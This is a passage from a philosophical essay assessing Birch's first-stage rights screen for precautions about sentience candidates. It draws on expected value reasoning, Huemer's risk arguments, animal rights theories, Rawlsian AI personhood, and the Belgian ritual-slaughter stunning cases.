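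A firm screen of this kind would protect people from torture, slavery and forced experiments, but it would do much less about the precautions that most worry Birch's readers. A ban on most driving, or on all pesticides, could restrict people's lives heavily and still pass the legal half of the screen, as the COVID-19 lockdowns did. Such a ban would go on to the later tests unless the panel found it contrary to shared moral values.

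Birch expects panels to reject bans on driving and pesticides under his third test, because they are not reasonably necessary. But members might be so struck by the number of insects that they set the acceptable risk at a level only a total pesticide ban could meet. The ban would then be the only adequate option, and its burdens would count as necessary however large they were. Large numbers, which could not justify slavery, would thus influence the decision through the second test, and only the consistency test could still stop the ban.

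The arguments for a firm first screen do not justify using it to remove measures that are simply too burdensome. A lawyer can see that a plan involves slavery without knowing how many insects it would save, but nobody can judge whether a farmer's lost income is too great a burden without asking what the measure would achieve.

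## The case for weighing everything

Some philosophers would always ask what a measure would achieve before rejecting it, even if it violated a right on Birch's list. They agree that a right can be a very strong reason against a measure, and that the benefits of slavery would almost never justify it, but they would still weigh those benefits. If this view is correct, a separate first screen is at best unnecessary and at worst excludes the measure that should be chosen.

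### Expected value and uncertain sentience

The usual way to weigh possible suffering is to multiply how bad it would be by how likely it is. Under this expected value principle, a being with a 10% chance of sentience counts for a tenth as much as it would if we were sure it was sentient. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2018) compared this principle with two simpler ones. An "incautionary" principle permits us to treat a being of uncertain sentience as if it felt nothing, and a precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient. Sebo found the incautionary principle less plausible than either of the others.

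Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that much of what people call precaution is expected value reasoning. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is worthwhile because the expected loss is 10. Someone who was cautious in a stricter sense would also give up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is 5.

Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and kept her intubated for months without sedation. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think expected value can explain why the doctors should have sedated her. Sedation is a small burden, and even a small chance that she was conscious and in agony outweighs it. Weighing expected value therefore leads to a sensible decision in one of Birch's own central cases, without a rule that removes options in advance.

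### How far Sebo goes

Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) stops well short of telling anyone to maximise expected value, though people often associate him with the radical end of this debate. As he explains in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), he argues in the book that a being deserves at least some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering for its own sake. He puts all vertebrates, many invertebrates and many future AI systems above that bar. In an earlier chapter, *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), he put the number of beings that deserve some consideration in the quintillions.

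How much consideration they deserve is a separate question. In *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, a book excerpt published by Literary Hub, Sebo imagines a rescue centre that can treat either ten injured elephants or ten million injured ants. He assumes that equal interests deserve equal weight, whichever animal has them, but he remains neutral on whether an elephant has more at stake than an ant. He is also neutral on what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", the view that the stakes of many ants can add up to more than those of a few elephants. The name adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population of barely happy people could be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

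According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, the book is also neutral between expected value and precaution. They report that in a 2023 article that assumed classical utilitarianism, Sebo did accept the rebugnant conclusion in principle. Even there he doubted it would be easy to give insects lives with more pleasure than pain, since so many die young.

Sebo's practical advice is mild. He says the risk to animals should be "one factor among many" when people judge a practice such as polluting a lake. He thinks humans might have a right to put themselves first for now, partly because they must look after themselves to help others well. He also thinks it is permissible in many cases to neglect the microbes in his own body. He favours policies that help both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming, but thinks people should put other species first if they become able to do so sustainably.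 None of this conflicts with first screening precautions for permissibility in principle, and Sebo summarises Birch's test for this without objecting to it.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether Sebo's principles justify so much restraint. If fish and insects together matter far more than humans, they say, his advice is like asking a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often. They raise a similar objection to Birch. Suppose his panel gave each species seats in proportion to its numbers, probability of sentience and degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about a hundred seats for every seat humans got. Humans also cannot safely appeal to their more sophisticated minds, because future AI systems might have even more sophisticated minds and claim priority on the same grounds.

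One of the two reviewers is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change any principle that implies this. Anyone who would change the principle is already ruling out certain results regardless of the calculation, which is close to what a first screen does.

### Different ways of being careful

People who agree to weigh everything may still weigh it differently. In his commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between competing forms of risk aversion, because they can support different policies. Rethink Priorities' *Risk aversion in wild animal welfare* (2023) compares three of them:

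- Outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. It favours very abundant animals, since the worst possibility is that an enormous number of them are suffering.
- Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to avoiding wasted or harmful effort. It favours animals that are very likely to be sentient.
- Ambiguity aversion favours reducing ignorance and choosing actions with predictable results, so it looks kindly on research.

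Three cautious officials with the same budget and evidence could therefore spend the money differently, one on insects, one on fish and one on a laboratory. A panel told only to weigh everything would not know which of them to follow. A list of absolute rights at least stays the same whatever the panel's attitude to risk.

Birch worries more about wrongly denying sentience than about wrongly attributing it, and Żuradzki also thinks that the justification for this should depend on the domain. In an earlier paper on laboratory substitutes for human brains, Żuradzki argued that regulation should take account of the consequences of both errors. This seems right. Sedating an unresponsive patient who feels nothing wastes a few drugs, whereas restricting research on a brain model that feels nothing may delay a treatment for people who are certainly suffering.

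### Would an unacceptable measure fail anyway?

The simplest argument against a first screen is that it is redundant. Suppose someone proposes to flog anyone who boils a crab alive. Flogging does so much harm that it should fail the reasonable necessity test. If it passed, it would still face the consistency test, which rules out measures that create a new threat as serious as the one they remove. An unacceptable measure will therefore fail a later test anyway, and if a measure would pass all three later tests, it is hard to see why anyone should call it unacceptable. On this argument, the first test can change the outcome only by wrongly rejecting an acceptable measure.

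The argument leaves out the first test's effect on the second. Suppose flogging is the only option that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the next most effective is a ban on selling live crabs to untrained handlers. Without the first test, the panel has to discard the sales ban at the second. It then either finds flogging necessary, because nothing else reduces the risk enough, or rejects it and has nothing left to recommend. If the lawyers remove flogging at the start, the sales ban becomes adequate, just as licensing did in the earlier example once the panel had ruled out a ban on farming. The first test therefore changes the result even if the panel would never have voted for flogging.

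Someone who wants to weigh everything can answer that the problem is removing options in stages. If the panel compared all the options at once, it could reject flogging and choose the sales ban. That would work, but it would give up much of what Birch wants from the procedure. He separates the tests so that everyone can see how much risk the panel accepts and which burdens it thinks people should bear, and a single comparison would make those judgements much harder to find.

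The redundancy argument is stronger against the moral half of the test, because the same people will vote again later. The early vote may also do harm. Birch wants reforms that all reasonable views can accept as fair. Sebo reports John Adenitire's worry that this could slow moral progress by letting any reasonable view that favours the status quo block a reform. A moral vote at the first stage could have the same effect, since a proposal may depart from shared values because those values have neglected animals.

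### When only a forbidden measure would work

One can imagine a terrible disaster that could be stopped only by a measure that an absolute rule forbids. The rule would then require people to let the disaster happen. Those who find this unacceptable conclude that no measure should be permanently ruled out.

Suppose a parasite is about to leave billions of people and animals in constant pain, and researchers can develop a treatment in time only by experimenting on fifty people without their consent. Many people who would normally condemn such experiments would at least hesitate to condemn these.

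The example is a problem only for the legal half of Birch's test, because a measure that this disaster justified would pass the moral half on either the strict or the contextual reading. The legal list has no exception for disasters, and the states that agreed to it had emergencies in mind. The treaty lets them suspend many rights in a public emergency, but not the rights on this list.

A citizens' panel also takes six days, and if there is time for that, there is usually time to look for another way. With billions at risk, fifty volunteers would surely come forward. A government with only hours to act would not wait for a panel, so the screen would not stop it from acting.

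A lasting disaster is harder for a defender of the screen to handle. If insects can suffer, pesticides and other human activities may be causing vast suffering every day, and a panel would have plenty of time to consider it. Anyone who counts that as an emergency must say the exception already applies. This makes the argument more relevant to Birch's subject than it first seems, but it also gives people a strong reason to resist it, because an exception meant for the rarest disasters would become permanent once estimates of insect suffering were high enough.

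### Small chances of violating a right

A more technical argument requires no catastrophe. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. They assume that an absolutist would forbid this if the skier posed the threat by accident, but might allow it if the skier meant to kill. Nobody knows whether the skier means to kill. An absolute ban on killing the innocent gives no guidance here until someone specifies how likely innocence has to be for the ban to apply.

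Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three views of when a ban applies to an act that might violate it. If the ban applies whenever there is any chance of a violation, it forbids almost everything. A ban on punishing the innocent, for example, would stop courts from punishing anyone, because any defendant might be innocent. If the ban applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third option is a threshold in between, such as a 10% chance of a violation.

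To see the trouble with a threshold, suppose a health ministry is planning two studies of unresponsive patients. Each has an independent 8% chance of including someone who never validly consented, and each would bring large benefits. Both are below the threshold, so each seems permissible whether or not the other goes ahead. But if the ministry runs both, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^2 = 0.1536$$

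or about 15%, which is above the threshold. The ministry may run either study, it seems, but it must not run both. Making each study safer only postpones the problem. If each carried a risk of 0.1%, the total would pass 10% at the 106th study.

A defender could say that the ministry should count the studies together, so that running one uses up most of the risk allowed for the other. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* notes a similar case, in which two harmless acts together break a promise that neither breaks alone. Huemer replies that the idea fails for large policies. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was just under one in 10,000, a million convictions would punish about a hundred innocent people. A 10% limit on the total risk would forbid the whole system. If each juror counted only their own past verdicts, one who had once convicted a defendant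 with a 4% chance of innocence might have to demand 99% certainty next time, while a new juror could settle for 95%.

Another defence is to limit the risk to each person, whatever the total. Huemer answers with the example of a soldier who has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building where there is a 10% chance that all 500 occupants are innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shooting but allows him to destroy a city.

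Huemer's own solution is to give each right a large but finite weight, with no threshold above which a risk is ruled out. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight $W$, a probability $p$ of that violation has weight $pW$. The two studies then count for $0.08W$ each and $0.16W$ together, and the ministry has to ask whether the benefits outweigh that.

Some philosophers still defend absolutism. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can offer satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Weighing everything also has trouble with small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how tiny probabilities of enormous stakes can dominate a decision, and counts this as a problem for both consequentialists and their opponents. Suppose there are $10^{30}$ microbes on Earth, with a one in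 a billion chance of being sentient, and that each would then matter a billionth as much as a human. Their expected weight would equal that of a trillion people.

One could avoid this by ignoring any being whose chance of mattering is below Sebo's bar of one in a thousand (Sebo leaves open whether such beings deserve some consideration). But then the puzzle about thresholds returns. If there were a thousand kinds of being, each with an independent one in 2,000 chance of mattering, the panel could ignore all of them, despite a 39% chance that at least one kind mattered.

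The risk argument is a serious objection to absolutism as a complete theory of how to act. It is a weaker objection to Birch's legal screen, which removes only clear violations, such as a plan to enslave farm workers. The ban can be limited to near-certain violations and still exclude some plans. Plans that merely might lead to a violation, such as the two studies, can go on to the later tests, where the panel weighs the risk. The lawyers will sometimes make debatable decisions about borderline plans, but the screen can still be useful.

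### Constraints that give way when enough is at stake

Huemer recommends a moderate position, a form of what philosophers often call threshold deontology. On this view, it is wrong to violate a right when the results would be only somewhat better, but permissible when enough is at stake. For instance, it might be wrong to kill one innocent person to save ten others, but permissible to kill one to save a thousand. This answers the emergency argument while keeping rights strong in ordinary life. It is also close to the version of the strict reading in which panel members imagine only disasters that experts think credible.

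Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, then killing someone is wrong when it saves 999 people but permissible when it saves 1,000, although the thousandth person matters no more than the others. It is difficult to see why the correct number would be a thousand instead of 900 or 5,000.

This objection seems weaker than it first appears. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is arbitrary compared with 31, but not compared with 100. On Huemer's version, the threshold is the point where the reasons on each side balance, so a small error in locating it should not matter much. A panel could also choose the threshold by vote, as it chooses an acceptable level of risk.

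Deciding what counts towards the threshold is much harder. If insect suffering counts, and the expected weight of the insects on sprayed land equals that of a billion people, a threshold of a thousand lives may have been passed long ago. A threshold deontologist could avoid this by denying that small harms to many beings add up to a large harm to one. Sebo describes such a view, on which one migraine is worse than any number of minor headaches. But he notes that refusing to add up welfare also seems to imply that a future with ten very happy people is better than one with ten billion happy people.

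If small harms add up, the panel needs a common unit. Huemer suggests measuring the weight of a reason by how much of some simple good would outweigh it, but Birch doubts that anyone has a defensible unit that covers both insects and people. Without one, a panel that used a threshold could not tell whether the fields already held enough insects to make slavery permissible.

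## The view that the beings themselves should set limits

Animal rights theorists reject the idea that only humans have the rights in question, which people may accept whether or not they think those rights can ever give way. To these theorists, Birch's first test protects humans absolutely but protects other beings only when most of the panel objects to what would happen to them.

The lawyers would strike out the earlier plan to experiment on ten unresponsive patients without their consent, however many later patients it might help. Another team might propose painful experiments on ten octopuses to learn how fishing crews could kill octopuses painlessly. This plan is also a precaution, because it aims to reduce the suffering of sentience candidates. But the lawyers would have no grounds to strike it out, so the panel would vote on it. If the plan passed, the octopuses' pain would count as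 one drawback among others in the later tests.

### Nozick's formula

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considered a view with much the same structure, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this view, we should maximise the total happiness of all living beings, but never sacrifice a human for anyone else's benefit. We may sacrifice an animal if other animals or people gain more than it loses.

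The first half of the formula doesn't quite fit Birch's view, since he doubts that anyone can add up welfare across species, but the second half fits his legal screen well.

Nozick thought the formula was inadequate. Even for animals, he wrote, utilitarianism "won't do as the whole story". He worried, for example, that if only total happiness counted, it would be permissible to kill someone painlessly and create an equally happy replacement. His example was a person, but many of us would also find it hard to accept killing a dog on those terms. He also doubted the human half of the formula, because he thought the constraint protecting a person might relax if slight discomfort to that person could save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering.

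Nozick then asked whether beings from another galaxy, as far above us as we suppose we are above animals, could sacrifice us for their greater benefit. Anyone who says no needs a reason for protecting humans that doesn't depend on our rank, and that reason might also protect some animals. Nozick's own argument for side constraints seems to apply to them. An octopus that suffers in the experiment gains nothing from the painless deaths of other octopuses, just as a sacrificed person gains nothing from the benefits to others. Nozick tried to explain people's special status by our ability to shape our lives according to an overall plan. But some of the unresponsive patients may have permanently lost that ability, and few people would conclude that doctors may experiment on them.

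### Rights for the animals

Some political theorists would give animals firm rights of their own. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that every sentient animal has basic rights that nobody may violate for the greater good, including rights against being killed, confined or tortured. They add rights that depend on how the animals relate to us, so that domesticated animals become fellow citizens and wild animals form something like sovereign nations. Alasdair Cochrane defends a shorter list in *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012). He bases rights on interests, and argues that most animals have an interest in avoiding suffering and staying alive but not in freedom for its own sake. On either view, a lawyer could rule out the octopus experiments as readily as the experiments on patients.

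Insects are the hardest case for such views. *Ethics for a tragic world*, a commentary on Birch's recent work, raises the problem that if insects are sentient and sentience is enough for robust rights against harm, much of what humans do is seriously wrong. *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (Pepper 2026) defends such rights anyway. According to Birch, Pepper answers that robust rights can conflict with one another and that a substantial human interest may sometimes prevail.

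Birch (2026), in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, replies that this doesn't help, because insects are dangerous only in large numbers, and a single insect hardly ever threatens anyone's health or food supply. To justify killing an insect that has a right to life, we would have to show that this particular insect poses a serious risk, and we almost never could. He makes the same point about dogs and rabies. If someone would kill every dog in a population because the dogs collectively pose too great a risk, they do not believe that each dog has a robust right to life.

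This is a good argument against giving insects a right to life, but a screen could include far fewer limits. The theologian Michael Banner's first principle is that people should never inflict harms of a certain degree and kind on an animal. European Union law on animal research has a similar rule against procedures that cause severe and probably long-lasting pain that nobody can relieve, although governments may allow them for exceptional scientific reasons. The law covers octopuses but not lobsters. A rule against the worst treatment would not stop farmers from controlling pests, though lawyers might have to decide whether it forbids slow-acting poisons.

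Birch comes close to such a rule when he says that people should simply stop an "indefensible activity", such as torturing an animal for fun. But he counts an activity as indefensible because the human reason for it is so weak, whereas Banner's rule depends on how badly the animal is harmed. An experiment that caused an octopus extreme pain in the search for a cancer drug could break Banner's rule without being indefensible in Birch's sense.

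Rights for sentience candidates would also bring back the problem of small chances. Nobody knows whether a lobster can suffer, so the law would have to specify how probable its sentience must be before an absolute right applies. And if everyone's rights were based on sentience, some humans might lose theirs. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel makes this objection in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026), and would instead grant rights according to an animal's species. In *In Defence of Sentient Rights*, Cochrane (2026) defends the sentience view against other objections from Fasel, including the charge that humans would always lose out when their interests clashed with those of animals. A screen could avoid excluding humans by keeping the existing list of human rights and adding some rights for animals.

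### The lowest common denominator

The legal scholar John Adenitire thinks the problem starts with Birch's search for agreement. In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, a 2026 commentary on the book, he argues that if a standard has to satisfy deeply divided ethical and religious views, animals may get only the minimum that all those views can accept. He thinks Birch risks lowering this minimum further by including academic positions on which animals have no moral status.

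Birch admits that his shared principles are "very thin", but thinks stronger ones would lose the consensus he needs. His own ethical views go further. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that sentience gets a being into the club of those that matter morally, and that "there's not really a VIP tier". But his first test gives absolute protection only to humans.

The charge seems right about the shared principles but less so about what a panel may recommend. All sides agree only that people should take proportionate steps, and a majority of the panel could then choose steps that the least demanding view would reject. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, reported in *Citizens' Assembly urges UK Government to act on animal welfare pledges* (2025) that one assembly wanted meat packets to carry codes linking to photographs of welfare conditions, like the warnings on cigarettes. This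 goes beyond a minimum that everyone could accept, though it leaves people free to buy the meat.

Adenitire concedes that a rights-based standard is less likely to be adopted. This is a serious drawback when the animals are suffering now. According to LSE, Birch's university, the 2021 review's recommendation against octopus farming contributed to bans in Washington State and California. Those bans spare octopuses from farming without requiring anyone to agree that they have rights.

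### Live boiling and the option of doing nothing

A second asymmetry is that Birch applies the first test to proposed responses to a risk, but not to the practices that create the risk. A rule about cooking lobsters has to pass the test, while the cooking can continue for years without anyone having to argue that it is permissible in principle.

Suppose restaurants boil lobsters alive, and a panel is considering two reforms. One would require cooks to stun lobsters first, as Switzerland has done since 2018. The other would ban restaurants from selling lobster. The panel asks whether each reform goes too far for cooks and diners. If the reforms each fail at least one of the four tests, live boiling continues, even though the panel never voted to accept it.

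We could change this by requiring "do nothing" to pass the test too. On the strict reading, the panel would ask whether any circumstances could justify boiling a lobster alive. Some probably could, such as those of a starving sailor who has boiling water but no knife, so doing nothing would pass and the change would achieve very little. On the contextual reading, members would ask whether restaurants that could buy stunning equipment may go on boiling lobsters alive, and they might well say no. A fixed rule of Banner's kind could forbid this without a vote, if legislators had listed live boiling among the forbidden harms.

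Removing a ban from the options can lower the standard for the rest, but removing inaction would not change the standard for the two reforms, because doing nothing normally leaves the most risk. Excluding inaction would mainly matter if the panel rejected both reforms as too burdensome. The panel could then no longer let live boiling continue by default, and would have to look for a third reform or reconsider the ban.

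The panel can reject inaction under the adequacy test without any of this. Suppose experts judge serious suffering to be a "realistic possibility" under live boiling and "highly unlikely" with stunning. If the panel will not accept a likelihood of suffering above "unlikely", doing nothing is inadequate and compulsory stunning is adequate. Birch could fairly say that the panel does test the practice, but a day later, when it judges adequacy.

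But this depends on where the panel sets the acceptable risk. If members accept a realistic possibility of serious suffering in lobsters, doing nothing becomes adequate, and it costs restaurants nothing. Compulsory stunning then seems to fail the third test, because it costs more than adequacy requires. The panel might still reject doing nothing under the consistency test. Birch wants any difference in how well we protect two groups of animals to rest on evidence rather than prejudice, and he says there would be something obviously wrong about boiling a bird alive. But the panel would already have ruled out stunning by then, so it would have no reform left to recommend, and restaurants could keep boiling lobsters alive. A rule that excluded live boiling at the start would prevent this.

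Elsewhere, Birch does want the people who run a practice to justify it. He has heard people in the shellfish industry defend cutting off shrimps' eyestalks, which farmers do to make females breed, by saying there is no "proof" that it causes suffering. He calls this a bias in favour of the status quo. For new kinds of farming, he thinks the company should pay for the research needed to write welfare standards, which should be in place before anything goes on sale. In his 2026 work on Gandhi, whose approach he does not fully endorse, he similarly defends the idea that people should look for a peaceful solution first and use violence only once they have shown it to be unavoidable. A restaurant that could stun its lobsters would have trouble showing that it had to kill them without stunning. The first test could fairly easily include this demand for justification, at least for practices that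 cause severe harm.

### Persons who may feel nothing

Everyone in this debate so far treats sentience as the main reason to protect a nonhuman being. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could have the same moral status as humans without feeling anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person as someone with two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good (roughly, a view of what is worth pursuing in life). On this conception, anyone with both powers counts as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice, and they argue that neither power requires sentience.

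They don't believe that current AI systems have these powers, or that future systems will develop them by accident. Engineers would probably have to design for them. The powers would also have to last, because Rawls ascribes them to people over a complete life. An AI system that ran for only a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses. Philosophers could add sentience to Rawls's requirements, abandon his conception, extend human rights and duties to artificial persons unchanged, or accept artificial persons while rethinking what everyone owes to everyone else. They tentatively prefer the last. Artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to continue existing, so identical treatment would be hard to justify.

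If they are right, a screen could protect quite different beings depending on why its authors think anyone has rights:

| Basis for rights | Patient who has permanently lost all experience | Lobster | AI with both moral powers but no feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Sentience, as Cochrane proposes | Doubtful | Protected if sentient | Not protected |
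| Species, as Fasel proposes | Protected | Protected if the law recognises its species | No clear answer |
| Rawls's two moral powers | Doubtful | Not protected | Protected, perhaps by different rights |

Birch also uses Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus" to describe the agreement against gratuitous suffering. But his precautions apply only to sentience candidates, so an AI system that clearly felt nothing would get none, however well it reasoned about justice. A screen for Rawlsian persons would protect that system and leave the lobster to the panel's vote. The screen would also need a different list of rights, because freedom from torture may mean little to a being that cannot suffer, while freedom from servitude could matter a great deal if the being has its own idea of how to live. Passing the screen would not settle whether the law should recognise such a being as a person.

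The table gives some reason not to base the whole screen on one capacity. Using either sentience or the moral powers as the only test would leave the patient's protection in doubt, and the patient is among the people who most need a right that doesn't depend on a vote.

### Expansion by human choice

Birch accepts that his procedure has a human-centred element. The first panel represents only human interests, and nobody can make it add members who speak for animals. He defends this by saying that "expansion through choice is better than forced expansion", because the wider public needs confidence in the results. A human society has to start from its current position and decide for itself to take other beings into account.

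Panels can do this by co-opting representatives, an idea Birch adapted from Cochrane. In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), Cochrane suggested that one citizens' panel should choose the members of another, which would then decide questions about animals. Birch also considered letting affected groups appear only as expert witnesses, but he could imagine someone objecting that these groups were more than a source of information and needed representation when the panel deliberated and voted. Co-opted members therefore provide information and also take part in deliberation and voting.

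Dividing 150 citizens into groups of 10 to 25 would produce 6 to 15 groups. If each group also had one animal representative, the representatives would make up about 4% to 9% of the voters. They could make sure every group heard the case for the lobsters, but their votes could rarely decide the outcome.

Members of a citizens' panel would also be speaking for beings whose experiences they have never had. Birch defends these panels partly by quoting W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote in defence of democracy that "only the sufferer knows his sufferings". Recovered patients can tell a panel what it was like to be unresponsive, but nobody can do this for a lobster. Birch replies that a panel of experts would have the same problem. That is true, but it seems to be a reason for fixed limits rather than for leaving everything to a vote.

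His more hopeful argument is that ordinary people care about animals more than the critics suppose. He took part in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' public discussions of genome editing in farm animals. The experts' report later described intensive farming as "entrenched". The public panel was less willing to take intensive farming for granted, and recognised that breeding disease-resistant animals might reinforce a trend that people ought to reverse. This is encouraging, but the discussions were about familiar farm animals, and people may care less about crabs.

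The philosopher Peter Carruthers once wrote that it is not wrong to ignore invertebrates' suffering, and suspected that most ordinary people would agree. Birch expects most people to disagree. He calls the rejection of animal cruelty "a basic human value", though he admits that even a verdict allowing octopus torture would carry weight in public policy.

That admission is in tension with what Birch says about veganism. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont imagines a panel that comes to support a law requiring everyone to be vegan. Birch answers that it would never be appropriate to defer to a panel on this, because such a law is so far from any existing consensus. If rejecting cruelty really is a basic human value, a licence to torture octopuses is at least as far from consensus, and elected representatives would have no more reason to defer to a panel that supported one. Birch could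 therefore withdraw the admission without changing his theory.

Birch could probably go further. The absolute rights in the first test bind panels because states chose to adopt them in a treaty, and states could also adopt a short list of things that nobody may do to a sentience candidate. Torture for amusement would be an easy first entry, since Birch holds that no reasonable view defends it. Humans would still be the ones choosing to expand the protections, and a lawyer could then remove the torture of octopuses from the options before the panel voted.

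## What human rights law excludes

The lawyers on Birch's panel already have a list of human rights to apply. He takes eight from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966:

- the right to life
- freedom from torture and from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment
- freedom from medical or scientific experimentation without consent
- freedom from slavery and servitude
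- freedom from imprisonment for being unable to fulfil a contract
- freedom from retrospective criminal laws
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

Birch proposes that any precaution violating one of these rights is automatically disproportionate and "should be taken off the table". Most of these rights would rarely affect an animal welfare law, but the rule against retrospective criminal laws could. If a parliament planned to make boiling lobsters alive a crime, and to let prosecutors charge chefs who had done it the year before, the lawyers would have to remove the retrospective part.

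Birch correctly lists the treaty's non-derogable rights. Article 4(2) names seven articles from which no state may derogate, one of which covers both torture and experimentation without consent. To derogate from a right is to suspend it temporarily, which a state may do only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But Birch also calls the listed rights absolute and writes that states cannot appropriately restrict them "in any circumstance, no matter how exceptional", which is true of only some of them.

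### Suspending a right and limiting it

The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, explained the difference between limiting and suspending a right in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). A state that limits a right leaves it in force but restricts what people may do under it, for reasons the treaty accepts even in normal times. For example, a state can restrict freedom of movement after a natural catastrophe. The Committee thinks this power is generally sufficient, so suspending the right would not be justified. Birch describes the COVID-19 lockdowns as suspensions of rights, but a lockdown could also be a lawful limitation that suspends no right.

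A state cannot suspend a non-derogable right, but it may still be able to limit it. The Committee gives the example of religion. Article 18(3) lets states limit the freedom to manifest a religion, by law, where this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others. The same conditions apply in emergencies and in ordinary times. The clause does not cover the freedom to hold a belief, so Article 18 contains an absolute right to hold a belief and a qualified right to manifest it.

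The Committee says that some rights, such as freedom from torture, are on the list partly because they belong to the basic norms of international law that no state may set aside. Others, including religious freedom, are there because it can never become necessary to suspend them. Presumably a state that can already close a place of worship to stop an infection has no need to suspend religious freedom altogether.

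Birch's list is also too short. The Committee names other acts that no emergency can justify, including hostage-taking, collective punishment and the forcible transfer of people without grounds that international law permits. The lawyers could therefore probably reject the plan to raze London as a forcible transfer, even if officials moved the residents out first. But Birch also says more generally that precautions should be compatible with international human rights law, so he could treat his eight rights as examples.

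### The Belgian rules on stunning

European judges have had to decide whether a government may restrict a right on Birch's list to spare animals pain. Belgian law had long required slaughterhouses to stun vertebrates before killing them, with an exemption for religious rites. Two of the country's three regions ended the exemption by decree, Flanders in 2017 and Wallonia in 2018. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024) sets out the history.

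The decrees allowed ritual slaughter but required reversible stunning that cannot kill the animal, such as an electric shock from which a sheep would recover if nobody cut its throat. Until this method became practical for cattle, slaughterers could stun them immediately after the cut instead. Lawmakers hoped that this would respect the religious requirement that the animal die from loss of blood, but many Jews and Muslims believe that any stunning before the cut makes the meat forbidden to them.

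Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law allowed the Flemish decree. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that member states may require reversible, non-lethal stunning without infringing fundamental rights (*Arrêt dans l’affaire C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België e.a*).

The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that the Flemish decree requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter limited the freedom to manifest a religion. But the decree affected only one aspect of the ritual, and it served animal welfare, an objective that EU law recognises. The court relied on a scientific consensus that prior stunning is the best way to reduce an animal's suffering when it is killed. It also noted that Flanders still allowed imports of meat from unstunned animals. It concluded that the decree struck a fair balance and was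 proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted this reasoning at length.

Jewish and Muslim applicants then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. The case was harder for Belgium because the Convention does not protect animal welfare. It allows limits on manifesting religion only for a closed list of purposes, much like those in Article 18(3), which does not include animal welfare. The applicants argued that all the listed purposes concern human interests.

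In February 2024 the court unanimously found no violation. For the first time it accepted that protecting animals can count as protecting "public morals", one of the purposes on the list. It had already accepted a British ban on fox hunting as a protection of morals in 2009, but that case concerned freedom of assembly. The court reasoned that public morals change over time and cover more than how people treat one another. As evidence that animal welfare was a widely shared value in Belgium, it noted that nobody in the two parliaments had voted against the decrees and only four members had abstained.

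The court then asked whether the decrees were proportionate. It gave Belgium a fairly wide margin of discretion, partly because European countries disagree about ritual slaughter. Both parliaments had consulted religious groups, vets and animal welfare organisations, and had looked for an alternative that restricted religion less. The applicants had not shown that suitable meat had become harder to get. The judges added that they were deciding only whether these two regions were allowed to require stunning, not whether states must do so.

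### Applying Birch's list literally

Applied literally, Birch's list would have excluded the Belgian decrees at the first test, before the panel could discuss them. The list includes freedom of religion, and Birch says states cannot restrict the listed rights in any circumstance. Two of Europe's most senior courts agreed that the decrees' stunning requirement restricted religious freedom, but still allowed it.

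Birch could answer that he excludes only precautions that violate a listed right, and that a lawful limit on a right is not a violation. This preserves his rule, but the lawyers then cannot decide on compulsory stunning at the first test, because whether it violates religious freedom depends on whether it is proportionate. The best solution is to keep the freedom to hold a belief on the absolute list and treat the freedom to act on it as a qualified right. Stunning rules would then go through to the panel.

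The UN Human Rights Committee was interpreting the Covenant, the treaty Birch relies on, when it used religion to show that states can limit a non-derogable right. Neither European court was interpreting the Covenant, and the European Convention's own list of non-derogable rights does not include religion. The Belgian case still shows how judges apply a very similar clause to animal suffering, though the Committee might judge a stunning requirement more strictly than the Strasbourg court did.

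### Whose morals count

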